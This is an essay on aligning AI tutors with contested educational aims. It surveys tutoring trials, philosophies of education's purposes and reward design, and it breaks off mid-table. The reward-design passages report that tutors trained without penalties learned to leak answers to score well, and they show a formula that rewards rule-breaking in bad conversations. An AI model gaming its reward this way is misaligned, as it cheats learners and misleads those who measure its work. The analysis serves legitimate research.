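# Whose goals should an AI tutor pursue? Value alignment in education when people disagree about its aims

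## What it means to align an AI tutor

An AI tutor is software that teaches through dialogue or exercises it selects. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Value alignment means making an AI system act on the goals or values it ought to serve. Learners, parents, teachers, governments and companies disagree about what those goals should be for a tutor because they want different things from education. None of them can fully state what they want, either.

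### From exercise software to language models

Tutoring software is much older than today's chatbots. Some of it chooses a student's next exercise using methods such as Bayesian knowledge tracing (1994), which estimates whether the student has mastered each skill and updates that estimate after every right or wrong answer. Other systems hold conversations. AutoTutor, from the early 2000s, did this well, but according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), its makers had to write every teaching move and feedback rule by hand. Today a developer can create a fluent tutor with a single written prompt, and Khanmigo, the tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, reaches millions of students.

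Some products now both answer students' questions and choose their exercises. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a Python course for Taipei high schools that used a chatbot for the first job and a separate algorithm for the second. The algorithm estimated each student's knowledge from their serious attempts at a problem and the quality of their chats. It then simulated many possible sequences of exercises and assigned the first exercise from the sequence with the best predicted performance. All 770 students in the analysis had the same chatbot, but a random half got the algorithm's exercises and the rest got a fixed list ordered from easy to hard. After five months, the algorithm's group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices, with the gain concentrated among beginners.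 The trial therefore measures the effect of choosing exercises this way, but not what the chatbot itself added.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, September 2026) compared AI tutors directly with human tutors. It tested 2,383 adults on the mathematical or verbal part of the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Each participant then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test with new questions. AI tutoring raised scores about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, roughly one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors outperformed AI tutors by 0.58 of a percentage point. The two groups met the study's statistical standard for equivalence on both parts of the exam combined and on mathematics alone, but not on the verbal part alone. One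 of the AI tutors that matched the humans cost about seven cents per session in computing, against an assumed human rate of $75 an hour.

These are gains on a test that paid volunteers, with a median age of 21, took straight after the lesson. Nobody checked what they remembered months later. No group spent the hour on practice questions alone, so some of the gain may come from practice rather than tutoring. Lasting learning is rarely tested in the wider literature either. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, ten measured learning in real students, and only one of those tested delayed retention or transfer to new material. They answer the question in their title with a "conditional yes" that depends on how the tutor structures its help, whether students engage with it, and when someone measures the result. Studying for the GRE also has an obvious goal, a higher score, while the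 goal of homework is rarely as plain.

### How goals get into a tutor

In exercise software, programmers write the goal into the code. Chung and colleagues' algorithm, for example, is written to maximise predicted performance. A language model's goals, or what look like goals from outside, come instead from its training text, preference training, rewards in reinforcement learning, and the instructions it receives in use.

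A developer first trains the model to predict a vast body of writing, little of it chosen with teaching in mind. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes a heavy skew towards text in which an answer directly follows a question, so a model trained on it tends to continue a question with an answer. The developer can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of a particular task (*A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research*, 2025). Transcripts of good tutoring are the obvious examples to use, and they do instil tutoring behaviour, but according to Macina and colleagues they also weaken the model's ability to solve problems.

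In preference training, human raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they would prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that score well. The method helps where nobody can write a good scoring rule by hand. According to Macina and colleagues, its weakness for teaching is that the usual version scores one reply at a time. A tutor's question may help the student only several turns later, and a rater who sees that reply alone will find it unhelpful. This bias comes from what raters look for, which developers can change. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) gives the example of LearnLM, a Google tutoring model whose developers collected human preferences to make it follow teaching instructions more closely.

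Reinforcement learning is the broader technique, in which a system tries things, receives a number as its reward, and changes to earn more. The number need not come from raters. Macina and colleagues had their tutor converse for up to 22 turns with a simulated student, a language model that stayed fixed throughout. The simulated student then attempted a new variant of the problem, and the tutor's reward was the improvement over the student's earlier success rate. A dialogue earned a fixed penalty if the tutor said something false or committed solution handover, which means giving the student the answer or leaving only trivial work. *PEARL* (2026), another recipe for training tutors, rewards a longer list of things, including accuracy, adaptive teaching and emotional support, and writing such a list means taking a position on what good teaching is.

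Instructions come last and are the easiest to change. A system instruction is text that the developer, school or teacher gives the model to guide its behaviour before the learner types anything. The deployer, meaning the school, ministry or company that provides the tutor to learners, can often write its own. Chung and colleagues told their chatbot to avoid giving answers until a student had shown substantial effort. Northcutt and colleagues told the GRE tutors to maximise how much the student learned, as measured by a later test, and called the test score the "ultimate goal". But they also told the tutors to speak to students about learning and their best GRE score, and never to tell them that the goal was the test score regardless of learning.

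A learner's messages are also instructions to the tutor, and learners press for answers. A school's request to withhold answers therefore works only if the model follows it despite the pupil's requests and earlier training that favoured giving answers. Macina and colleagues add that no prompt can specify every teaching judgement in advance.

### Putting a goal in and choosing one

All of this concerns how to put a goal into a system. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls this the technical part of alignment and separates it from the normative part, which concerns what values the system should have.

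Researchers call training a model to guide a learner's own work, rather than simply answer, pedagogical alignment. After Macina and colleagues trained their smallest model this way, an automatic scoring model rated its replies above what a human teacher had said at the same point in 78% of comparisons on one set of maths dialogues, up from 30% before training. At least by that measure, developers can train a model to pursue this goal. Whether a tutor should withhold an answer from a particular learner is a normative question, and pedagogical alignment assumes one answer to it.

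Gabriel doubts that the technical and normative parts of alignment can be separated, with engineers building a tutor that can pursue any goal and someone else choosing the goal afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises a quantity, so it suits goals that call for more of something much better than it suits rights or prohibitions. "Raise test scores" is easy to turn into a reward, but "never deceive the pupil" limits what the tutor may do in pursuing any goal, so a developer has to build it in differently, perhaps as a fixed penalty of the kind Macina and colleagues attach to false statements. Learning from examples does not avoid the normative question either, because somebody has to decide which teachers are good before a tutor can learn by imitating them.

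### An equation at ten at night

Suppose a 14-year-old asks an AI tutor at ten at night for the answer to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, which is due the next morning. This is an ordinary request. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. About four in ten had used them on maths problems, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

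Gabriel distinguishes six things with which an AI system could align, and a tutor would reply to the 14-year-old differently depending on which it followed. A tutor that follows *instructions* to the letter would reply "17". Gabriel illustrates the danger of literal obedience with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. If the teacher expects to see working, the number alone is little use even to a pupil who only wants to be finished. A tutor that follows *expressed intentions* would work out that the pupil needs something to hand in and write out the steps. Inferring that intention takes some knowledge of how schools work, and the intention may still be a bad one.

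Another target is *revealed preferences*, or what a person's behaviour shows they want. If a pupil has spent a month copying each solution and then closing the app, the tutor would offer the solution. Gabriel objects that the same behaviour fits many different goals. The pupil may dislike algebra, may be tired, or may have understood it weeks ago and see no point in ten more equations. Gabriel also objects that people choose things that harm them, and that people who have had little lower their wants to match. *Informed preferences*, or what the pupil would want if rational and informed of the facts, avoid some of these problems. A pupil who remembered that Friday's test has six such equations might ask for a hint instead. But a fully informed person can have any aim, so a pupil who foresees every consequence and does not care about algebra will still ask for the answer.

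Gabriel's fifth target is the person's *interest*, meaning what is objectively best for them, whether or not they want it now. He notes that most accounts of well-being include education, autonomy and physical health. At ten at night these conflict, because half an hour of hints would serve the pupil's education but going to bed would serve their health. An action can also be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel's example is theft. Similarly, copying homework might protect a pupil's grade but be unfair to classmates who did their own. His next target is *values*, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. A tutor aligned with values would consider honesty towards the teacher as well as the pupil's own good. Gabriel prefers this target because principles can combine the others, for instance by letting the learner direct the tutor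 within limits. This leaves open who chooses the principles, and he looks for a fair way to choose them rather than for the one true moral theory.

Gabriel worked out these targets mainly for one person and one machine. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) notes that most technical discussion of alignment has the same focus, and argues for including a range of voices. Several people besides the 14-year-old have a stake in how the tutor handles the equation.

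The parent might want the child to be asleep, to get a good mark, or to learn to do algebra without help, and may not know that the conversation is happening. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents thought their teenager did. The teacher probably set the equation to give students practice or to find out who cannot solve it yet, and a correct answer from a machine defeats both purposes.

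England's education ministry, in its product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2026), expects tutors to begin with hints or partial steps and to "only show a full solution after a genuine learner attempt". It also expects products to record when learners hand their thinking over to the system and to report the figures to teachers.

Because the company wants customers, it could favour either quick answers, which please pupils, or long chains of hints, which keep them on the app. The English standards forbid steering users towards prolonged use to raise revenue, according to Schools Week's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress*, but outsiders may find it hard to tell a patient tutor from one that wastes pupils' time.

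*Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (Shen, 2025) divides what needs aligning in education into values, goals and norms, which helps to sort these disagreements. Values are ethical principles such as equity, privacy and accountability. They are at issue when the tutor tells the teacher that a pupil asked for the answer. Goals are what education should achieve for the learner or for society, and Shen's range from critical thinking to civic responsibility. Norms are shared expectations about conduct, such as telling students when they are dealing with an AI system and keeping grades under human review. People can agree about one of the three and disagree about another. The parent and the teacher may both want the 14-year-old to learn algebra but disagree about whether someone helping at home may write out the solution.

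## The many aims of education

An educational aim is something education should achieve for the learner or for society, such as the ability to earn a living or to think independently. A course objective is much narrower. It states what a learner should be able to do by the end of a lesson or unit, such as "solve linear equations with the unknown on both sides". A teacher can use a short test to check whether a pupil has met that objective, but no such test will show whether the pupil is becoming an autonomous adult.

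The same objective can serve different aims. In *Good education in an age of measurement* (2009), the educational theorist Gert Biesta gives the example of mathematics. A teacher may want pupils to become proficient in it, to join a society that prizes it, or to use its reasoning to question tradition and common sense. Biesta also suggests teaching division through questions about fair sharing. An instruction to cover linear equations doesn't specify which aim to pursue, so it gives a tutor no basis for choosing between five more exercises and a long discussion of one strange equation.

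Biesta thinks the modern habit of talking about "learning" hides this gap, because the word refers to a process and leaves out what people learn and what for. For example, the GRE tutors' instruction to maximise learning had a definite meaning only because it specified a later test as the measure.

### What schools have been for

In 1918 the US Bureau of Education published an early official list of aims, *Cardinal Principles of Secondary Education*, by the Commission on the Reorganization of Secondary Education. At the time, only about one in nine children who started elementary school finished high school. The commission started from the activities of an ordinary adult, who has a family, an occupation, a community and some spare time, and derived seven "main objectives": health, command of fundamental processes (such as reading, writing and arithmetic), worthy home-membership, vocation,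 citizenship, worthy use of leisure, and ethical character. It called command of the fundamental processes indispensable but "not an end in itself", and it wanted schools to teach only subjects that contributed to the seven objectives.

Most of the list would still be acceptable in a school prospectus today, but parts of it are outdated. The commission wanted household arts to have a prominent place in every girl's schooling, because it expected most girls who took jobs straight after high school to leave them within a few years to run a home. A tutor that followed the 1918 aims would have steered girls towards household management.

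Labaree (1997), in *Public Goods, Private Goods*, attributes American disputes over schooling to three competing goals. Citizens want *democratic equality*. They depend on one another's political judgement, so they want schools to prepare every child with equal care and keep social differences from growing too large. Taxpayers and employers want *social efficiency*, meaning a workforce with the skills the economy needs. Everyone benefits from productive workers, but people left to themselves would let others pay for the training. The individual consumer of education wants *social mobility*, an advantage over other people in the competition for good positions.

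Democratic equality and social efficiency treat education as a public good, which benefits even people who have no children at school. Social mobility treats it as a private good that not everybody can have, since an advantage over others disappears once they have it too. Biesta's example is the British government's target of sending half the population to higher education. Once half have degrees, a degree sets its holder apart less, and people need one from a highly ranked university to get the same distinction.

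Labaree argues that the goal of social mobility has come to dominate American schooling, so that students pursue credentials more than knowledge. In an October 2025 interview for the National Education Policy Center's *NEPC Talks Education*, he describes students asking whether something will be on the test as a symptom of this. He also says AI suits students who want only the credential, because it will read the book and write the paper for them. A tutor that served only this goal would have little reason to withhold an answer, as long as the pupil got the grade.

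Biesta classifies education by what it does to the learner. *Qualification* gives people the knowledge, skills and judgement to do something, from practising a trade to understanding politics. *Socialisation* brings them into existing social, cultural and political orders, often without anyone intending it. *Subjectification* is roughly the opposite, because the learner becomes a person with some independence from those orders. Biesta expects all three to overlap in most lessons but sees a potential conflict between subjectification and the other two.

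In *What should educational institutions be for?*, MacAllister (2016) doubts that a discussion of purposes needs these three headings. He also finds subjectification elusive and notes that Biesta himself says educators cannot plan to produce it. If so, a developer could not write a reward for it either, though a tutor's design could still give students more or less opportunity for it.

### Goods, shares and limits

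In *Educational goods and values*, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift and the education policy specialists Helen Ladd and Susanna Loeb offer a framework for people who have to choose between policies or lessons. They begin with *educational goods*, the knowledge, skills, attitudes and dispositions that can help a person or others to flourish, meaning that their lives go well. Education can provide only opportunities to flourish, since people can choose badly or have bad luck.

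A complete list of these goods would be unmanageable, so they name six capacities that everyone in a modern society should have:

- **Economic productivity:** taking part effectively in the economy, with a disposition to work that leaves room for friends, family and leisure.
- **Personal autonomy:** making well-informed judgements about how to live and acting on them, even against parental pressure towards a faith or an occupation.
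- **Democratic competence:** using political institutions to press one's own interests while giving due weight to other people's.
- **Treating others as moral equals:** regarding all people as having the same basic status, whatever their race, sex, religion or nationality.
- **Healthy personal relationships:** the openness, kindness and trust on which lasting relationships depend.
- **Personal fulfilment:** finding satisfaction in pursuits such as music, sport, mathematics or religious practice, including some that a child would never meet at home.

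The distribution of these goods matters as well as their amount. *Adequacy* requires that everyone has enough to reach some threshold, such as earning a living wage or acting as a democratic citizen, but it gives no guidance on how to use the resources left over once everyone has reached it. *Equality* matters partly because some educational goods are positional: their worth to one person depends on how much others have. Pursuing equality alone can mean making some people worse off without helping anyone. *Benefiting the less advantaged* permits inequalities that improve things for those with the worst prospects. A tutor that raises strong pupils' scores by ten points and weak pupils' scores by five may bring more pupils up to an adequate level, but it also widens the gap between strong and weak pupils. Whether it is an improvement can therefore depend on which of the three values is applied.

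Brighouse and colleagues add five *independent values*, which are neither educational goods nor ways of distributing them. One is respect for democratic processes: officials may have to forgo a fairer school budget if they could pass it only by hiding it from voters. Another is freedom of residence and occupation, which rules out conscripting talented people as teachers. They also include other things the school budget could buy, such as health care and housing, as well as parents' interests in how their children grow up. In *Two Worries about Educational Goods*, Hand (2020) would replace parents' interests with a narrower set of parental rights.

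The remaining independent value is *childhood goods*, such as purposeless play, curiosity and carefreeness. These matter whatever their later effects, because childhood is itself part of a life. The authors imagine a case where frequent, rigorous tests are the best way to raise achievement and do no lasting harm, but make some children very anxious. They think it could be right to give up some achievement to spare those children that misery.

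Lindblom (2018), in *Goods, Principles, and Values in the Brighouse, Ladd, Loeb and Swift Framework*, objects to the framework's separation of childhood goods from educational ones. He imagines a technology that downloads a whole education into the brain on the first morning of adulthood. Even if it worked perfectly, he argues, children who skipped school would lose something valuable, including the experience of being curious and finding things out. If Lindblom is right, a pupil's enjoyment of a tutoring session is part of what makes it good education. The original framework can also give that enjoyment great weight, but as a separate good to be balanced against educational ones.

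Brighouse and colleagues recommend that decision-makers identify the values at stake, find the available options, use evidence to judge how each option affects those values, and choose the best option overall. In their example, an official must choose between proposed schools. School A would raise disadvantaged students' achievement most, but through severe discipline that makes many children unhappy. School B would raise it slightly less and do better on other educational goods, and school C would do best on democratic competence. The official can use the procedure to work out what to find out about each school, but it does not determine which to choose. In *Educational Goods* (2020), a summary of their book of the same name, Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues write that they "offer no guidance for weighing values".

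The table matches the four schemes roughly. They agree most about work and citizenship.

| Aim | Seven principles (1918) | Labaree's three goals | Biesta's three functions | Brighouse and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Vocation | Social efficiency | Qualification | Economic productivity |
| Citizenship | Citizenship | Democratic equality | Qualification and socialisation | Democratic competence, treating others as equals |
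| Independent thought | No separate entry | No separate entry | Subjectification | Personal autonomy |
| Advantage over others | No entry | Social mobility | No entry | Recognised as an effect of positional goods, not as an aim |
| Relationships and enjoyment | Home-membership, leisure | No entry | No separate entry | Healthy relationships, personal fulfilment |
| A good childhood | Partly, under health and leisure | No entry | No entry | Childhood goods |

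### Is there one objective behind them all?

These lists suggest an argument that education has no universal objective, meaning no single goal that every learner, parent, teacher and government has reason to accept as the one to pursue:

1. Education has several aims.
2. The aims sometimes conflict in practice.
3. No common scale ranks them.
4. Reasonable people weigh them differently.

One could argue that the many aims of education are all means to a single one, human flourishing. Brighouse and colleagues come close to this view, since opportunities to flourish underlie their whole list of capacities. But they also say that an instruction to produce such opportunities is not much help on its own, and that no theory of flourishing is generally accepted. Some philosophers think flourishing consists in feeling happy, others in having one's preferences satisfied, and still others in things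 like health, worthwhile work and close relationships. A developer who wanted a tutor to promote flourishing would have to choose between these theories, which can favour different lessons.

Rationality is another possible aim. Hand argues that the six capacities leave out responsiveness to reasons, which is "arguably the most fundamental" one for educators. He says that people who deny climate change or refuse to vaccinate their children can be productive, autonomous, politically competent and fulfilled, have good relationships and treat others as equals, and still ignore decisive reasons. Greater autonomy would not solve this, because the framework describes autonomy as living in line with what matters to oneself, and a person can do that while being wrong about vaccines.

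Hand's criticism shows that rationality is an important aim missing from the list, but it does not reduce the other aims to rationality. He says that each of the six capacities involves knowledge, skills and attitudes beyond responsiveness to reasons, and that he has no tidy way to fit rationality in. A good friend, for instance, needs warmth as well as good judgement. His criticism therefore does not give a tutor one overriding job, as it would if all six capacities were forms of rationality.

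Value pluralists, most famously Isaiah Berlin, hold that there are several fundamental values and that none reduces to another. Lindblom notes that, on this view, the educational goods need no single foundation.

**Conflict in practice.** Aims support each other more often than the argument might suggest. Reading serves work, citizenship and private pleasure at once, and Lindblom criticizes the framework for dwelling on independent values that get in the way of education and neglecting those that support it. Still, some aims call for opposite arrangements. Brighouse and colleagues give the example of sorting pupils into classes by measured ability. Supporters say it builds economically useful skills, while opponents fear that it teaches children to see one another as unequal, especially where measured ability correlates with race or social class. Labaree finds the same tension between shared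 schooling, which suits citizenship, and ambitious parents' wish to get their children something better than others have. He regards such tensions as built into schools and impossible to resolve. Even if he is right, plenty of homework questions raise no conflict, so the premise holds only for some choices.

Brighouse and colleagues admit that, "like most everybody else", they have no way to measure the elements of flourishing in a common unit. Such a unit may still be possible, but a developer cannot design a tutor around one that nobody has found.

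In cost-utility analysis, researchers ask education experts how much weight each outcome deserves, then combine the outcomes into a single score. The weights reflect those experts' preferences, and another panel might choose different ones. The calculation applies the weights consistently but does not show that they are the right ones.

Many comparisons don't need a common scale. If two ways of teaching fractions work equally well but one makes children miserable, the other is better on any sensible weighting. A common scale is necessary when each option is better in some way that matters, as with the official's three schools.

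**Different weights.** Surveys give this premise some support, though many use questions poorly suited to testing it. The Hunt Institute's *Across the Aisle* (2026) reports a poll of 1,100 likely US voters conducted in November 2025. Asked how important it was to them that officials address various issues, 92% said it was important to address students reading below grade level, with almost no difference between Democrats (92%), independents (91%) and Republicans (93%). The same share considered teaching real-world skills for the future workforce important. The parties diverged on cultural questions. For example, 67% of Republicans considered a ban on teaching about race and racism important, compared with 37% of both Democrats and independents.

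Respondents could call every item on the list important, and they called most of them important. This wide agreement that several aims matter supports the premise about several aims better than the one about weights. Calling an issue important also doesn't mean supporting it. The researchers also found that voters who shared a value described it differently. When discussing equality, Democrats and independents often spoke of "equity" and Republicans of "fairness".

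Surveys reveal more when they make people choose. For *2026 Schooling in America*, Ritter, Aldis and DiPerna (2026) asked American parents in March and April 2026 for their top three reasons for choosing their child's school. Moral instruction, including character and values, made the top three for 27% of private-school parents and 15% of parents at ordinary public schools. Test scores made the top three for 12% to 16% of parents across all types of school, including home schools. The survey's publisher, EdChoice, campaigns for school choice. Parents' reasons for picking a school can also differ from their views about what education is for. For example, the most common reason among public-school parents was location.

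The most direct evidence is a 2022 survey of 1,010 American adults by the think tank Populace, which the journalist Libby Stanford (2023) reports in *College Readiness Shouldn't Be a Top Priority for K-12 Anymore, Survey Shows*. Respondents wanted schools to put preparation for careers and basic life skills ahead of preparation for college.

These surveys do not show that the disagreements are reasonable. Some would disappear if people knew more about what schools do, and others may rest on prejudice. But it is hard to say that a parent is mistaken to accept slightly lower marks for a happier child, or to refuse. The same person can even hold both attitudes Labaree describes, voting for equal schools as a citizen and hiring a tutor to put her own child ahead. Research can show what people would give up with each choice, but Labaree concludes that setting goals is a political matter, which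 research into "what works" cannot settle.

### How much agreement is enough?

Lindblom is more hopeful about agreement. He expects that followers of Kant, utilitarians, pluralists and believers in flourishing could, "with a little work", all accept the six capacities as a useful list, each for their own reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Many liberals think the state should stay neutral about which lives are good, and a state that promotes flourishing has to take a view on that. But if Lindblom is right, a ministry could use the list without deciding which of these moral outlooks is correct.

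Such a consensus would help a developer by ruling out, for instance, a tutor that ignored citizenship altogether or one that taught contempt for other races. But people who agree on the list of capacities can still disagree about whether to spend an hour on something that serves one capacity but neglects another. To derive a single objective from the list, they would also have to agree on how much weight each capacity should get, and Lindblom does not argue that they agree on this.

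Basic literacy and numeracy are a harder case for the argument. Voters of all parties want children to read, and the commission of 1918 thought reading and arithmetic indispensable. People with quite different aims agree on these skills because nearly every aim requires them. Holding a job, following an election, questioning a parent's religion and enjoying a novel all depend on being able to read. For a tutor that teaches seven-year-olds to read, "bring every child to a competent level" comes close to a universal objective.

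Even the agreement on literacy has limits. Brighouse and colleagues point out that literacy mattered much less for earning a living in the 1700s, so the objective depends on the society. It is also less useful for deciding how a child should spend time once the child reads competently, when more reading practice competes with science, music or play. And 92% of voters can call reading important and still disagree about how many music lessons to give up for it. People do share some objectives, particularly at the basic level, so the argument should conclude only that no single objective covers everything a tutor might do.

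### One hour before a test

Suppose the 14-year-old from the earlier example has an hour with an AI tutor the evening before a maths test. They could spend it on exam drill, with more equations like 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. They could spend it on open inquiry instead. The tutor might change the right-hand side to 3x + 5, ask why no value of x works any more, and let the pupil look for a right-hand side that makes every value work. Or the tutor could suggest stopping for the night so the pupil can rest.

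If the test decides who enters the advanced class, drill serves Labaree's goal of social mobility, and it helps this pupil most if classmates do not also drill. A taxpayer gains nothing from the change in ranking and should prefer whichever activity builds lasting skill. A citizen would worry about classmates who have no tutor. Under all three goals, rest matters only if a tired pupil learns less or does worse.

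In Biesta's terms, drill contributes to qualification, and it may also socialise the pupil into thinking that mathematics is whatever appears on tests. Inquiry leaves more room for subjectification, because the pupil has to reason about why a familiar procedure fails. It leaves less room if the tutor steers every reply towards a conclusion chosen in advance.

The 1918 commission's principles give more support to rest, since they include health and leisure, although the commission wanted the leisure to be "worthy", such as music or time with friends. Drill counts as practice in fundamental processes. But the commission also thought that older pupils often become more proficient by applying these skills to new material than by formal review, which favours the inquiry.

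Applying Brighouse and colleagues' framework requires more facts about the pupil. If failing would keep the pupil out of later courses, drill protects an adequate education and the pupil's future productivity. If the pupil is sure to pass, a few extra marks add little, while the strange equations might contribute to personal fulfilment and, Hand would add, to responsiveness to reasons. Rest protects a childhood good. Lindblom would count the pupil's pleasure in the puzzle as an educational gain in its own right.

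Sometimes almost any weighting of the aims leads to the same recommendation. A pupil who can already solve these equations and is falling asleep should stop, and one who is wide awake and will fail without practice should probably practise. But suppose the pupil will probably pass, likes puzzles and is slightly tired. Two developers could agree on exactly what drill, inquiry and rest would each do for this pupil and still build tutors that make different recommendations, because one developer gives more weight to marks and the other to enjoying mathematics.

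## Why an educational objective cannot be written out in full

Suppose the two developers, and everyone else with a stake in how the 14-year-old spends the evening, come to agree that the tutor's one aim should be for the pupil to learn mathematics. Somebody still has to turn that aim into an objective, meaning the exact quantity or instruction the system will pursue, and the aim leaves open what counts as learning. The pupil might show what they have learned by solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 again tomorrow, by solving 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8 instead, by solving either of them in June, or by explaining why it is safe to subtract 2x from both sides. Some pupils can do one of these and not the others.

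An objective is *incompletely specified* when, in cases that matter, it fails to distinguish what serves the aim from what doesn't, or ranks what doesn't above what does. Even a person with perfectly settled aims would have this problem, so it differs from disagreement about aims. Showing the result to whoever wrote the objective helps tell the two problems apart. Suppose a teacher asks for higher quiz scores and gets a tutor that reads out the answers. If she objects that this isn't what she meant, her objective was incomplete and she can try to rewrite it. If she is satisfied but a parent objects, the two of them want different things, and rewriting the objective more carefully won't resolve their disagreement.

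Rewriting has its own difficulty, because the teacher can only rule out what she thinks of. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, uses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "unforeseen instantiation" for people's inability to anticipate every situation an autonomous system may encounter. Nobody can check everything a language model might say to a teenager about algebra in the way a programmer can check all 200 exercises in a drill program.

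### How much help to give

At every turn of a conversation, a tutor has to decide how much to help. If the tutor helps too little, the student stays stuck, but if the tutor helps too much, the tutor does the work and the student learns nothing. Learning scientists call this the *assistance dilemma*. Human tutors face it too. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which adults taught young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors showed the child how to assemble the whole puzzle and then asked the child to repeat it, an approach that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

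LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* places the question of how much to help students at the centre of the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and drill and supporters of discovery. LearnLab expects neither side to win, because the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on how much the student already knows. If so, a developer can't write down the right level as a rule. "Give the right amount of help" is true but too vague for a system to follow. A more precise rule, such as "never give the answer", would be wrong for a pupil who has spent twenty minutes looking for a lost minus sign.

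Developers can try to get around this by rewarding the result of the help instead of specifying how much help to give. If a program can measure how much the student learned, reinforcement learning might find the right amount.

### Rewarding success on the tutored problem

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of this kind, now known as TutorRL. A language model acting as tutor discussed a maths problem with a second model acting as student. The student model then attempted the same problem several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts.

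The student made these attempts with the whole conversation still in view. If the tutor had said "x is 17", the student only had to copy it, so telling was the easiest way to earn the reward. To discourage this, the researchers had other language models judge each conversation for leaked answers and for helpfulness, and subtracted a penalty, written λ, if any judge rejected it:

reward = share of correct attempts − λ (if a judge rejects the conversation)

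Suppose that telling students the answer leads to 90% correct attempts and patient guidance leads to 60%. With no penalty for telling, the average reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.6 for guidance. A penalty of 0.2 reduces the reward for telling to 0.7, which is still higher than the reward for guidance. A penalty of 0.5 reduces it to 0.4, so training favours guidance.

The trained tutors moved in the direction this arithmetic predicts. With no penalty, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points from before the conversation to after it, and the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. A penalty of 0.5 brought these figures to 30.9 points and 25.1%, and a penalty of 1.5 to 21.2 points and 5.4%. Larger penalties generally reduced both leaks and student gains, though a penalty of 1.0 produced more leaks than 0.75. Tutors trained with little or no penalty also gave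 hints that stopped short of the full solution, such as feeding the student fragments like "2+3=?".

The size of the penalty sets how many correct answers are worth giving up to avoid one rejected conversation. Training cannot determine the right size, so the developer has to choose it. Two developers who both wanted only that pupils learn mathematics could choose differently because they had different hunches about how much telling pupils the answer harms learning.

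### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues, two of whom had worked on TutorRL, changed the test so that telling would no longer raise the score. Their procedure for each problem runs as follows:

1. A program looks up how often the simulated student solves a *variant* of the problem without help. The variant has new numbers or a new story but the same method of solution. The researchers estimate this rate beforehand from 16 attempts.
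2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The tutor sees neither the variant nor the official answer to the original.
3. The program replaces everything the tutor said with "(hidden)" and keeps everything the student wrote.
4. The student attempts the variant 16 times with only this censored transcript in view.

One original problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. Its variant asks the same about 34,034, which gives 50. Telling the student "53" doesn't help with the variant. Explaining how to divide by small primes in turn doesn't help either, because the tutor's explanation disappears before the test. But if the tutor gets the student to write out the method in the student's own message, the student can still read it while solving the variant.

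The program then compares the success rates before and after the conversation:

gain = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

This is the *normalised gain*, the improvement divided by the largest possible improvement. A student who solves the variant 25% of the time before the conversation and 40% afterwards has improved by 15 percentage points out of a possible 75, so the gain is 0.20. If the success rate falls, the program uses the plain difference, so a drop from 40% to 25% counts as −0.15.

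The measure comes from physics teaching, where Hake's *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* used it to compare 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students in all. Traditional courses averaged 0.23 and courses with active learning 0.48, according to the University at Buffalo's *Evidence of Active Learning's Effectiveness*. Normalising makes groups with different starting points comparable, but it also builds in a view about whose progress counts. A rise from 80% to 84% earns 0.20, the same as the rise from 25% to 40%. A school that wants above all to bring weak pupils up to an adequate level may value the fifteen points at the bottom far more than the four at the top.

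Besides the gain, the reward includes the fixed penalty for making false statements or handing over the solution. A separate language model checks for each by majority vote, and a conversation that fails either check earns −0.2, however large the gain. Because telling students the answer no longer raises the gain, the researchers didn't have to tune this penalty, and they used the same settings for tutors of every size.

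"Handing over the solution" needed a definition too. The judge rejects a conversation if the tutor names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do. This applies even when the tutor phrases the hint as a question, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" The correctness condition grew to cover much more than correctness. Under it, the judge also rejects conversations in which the tutor lets a student's mistake stand, uses emojis, repeats itself, or asks the student to repeat what they have just said.

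Another term in the reward keeps conversations affordable and has nothing to do with learning. It scales down a positive gain when the tutor's messages or private reasoning run too long. If every message is 300 tokens (words or parts of words), twice the allowance, a gain of 0.20 counts as 0.10. The reward therefore already combines the learner's interest with that of whoever pays for the computing.

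Even this short formula can give a tutor a higher reward for breaking the rules than for following them when a conversation is going badly enough. A conversation that meets both conditions but lowers the student's success rate by 0.3 earns −0.3, while one that hands over the answer and lowers the success rate by the same amount earns −0.2. Macina and colleagues do not report a tutor that learned to do this, and large drops may be too rare to matter, but probably no one intended the formula to work this way.

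### Training without the two conditions

To find out what each part of the method did, Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor with one part removed at a time. They tested every version in the same way, on 494 problems not used in training. The last column repeats the earlier comparison with human teachers' replies for every version.

| Version | Normalised gain | Dialogues with solution handover | Preferred to human teacher |
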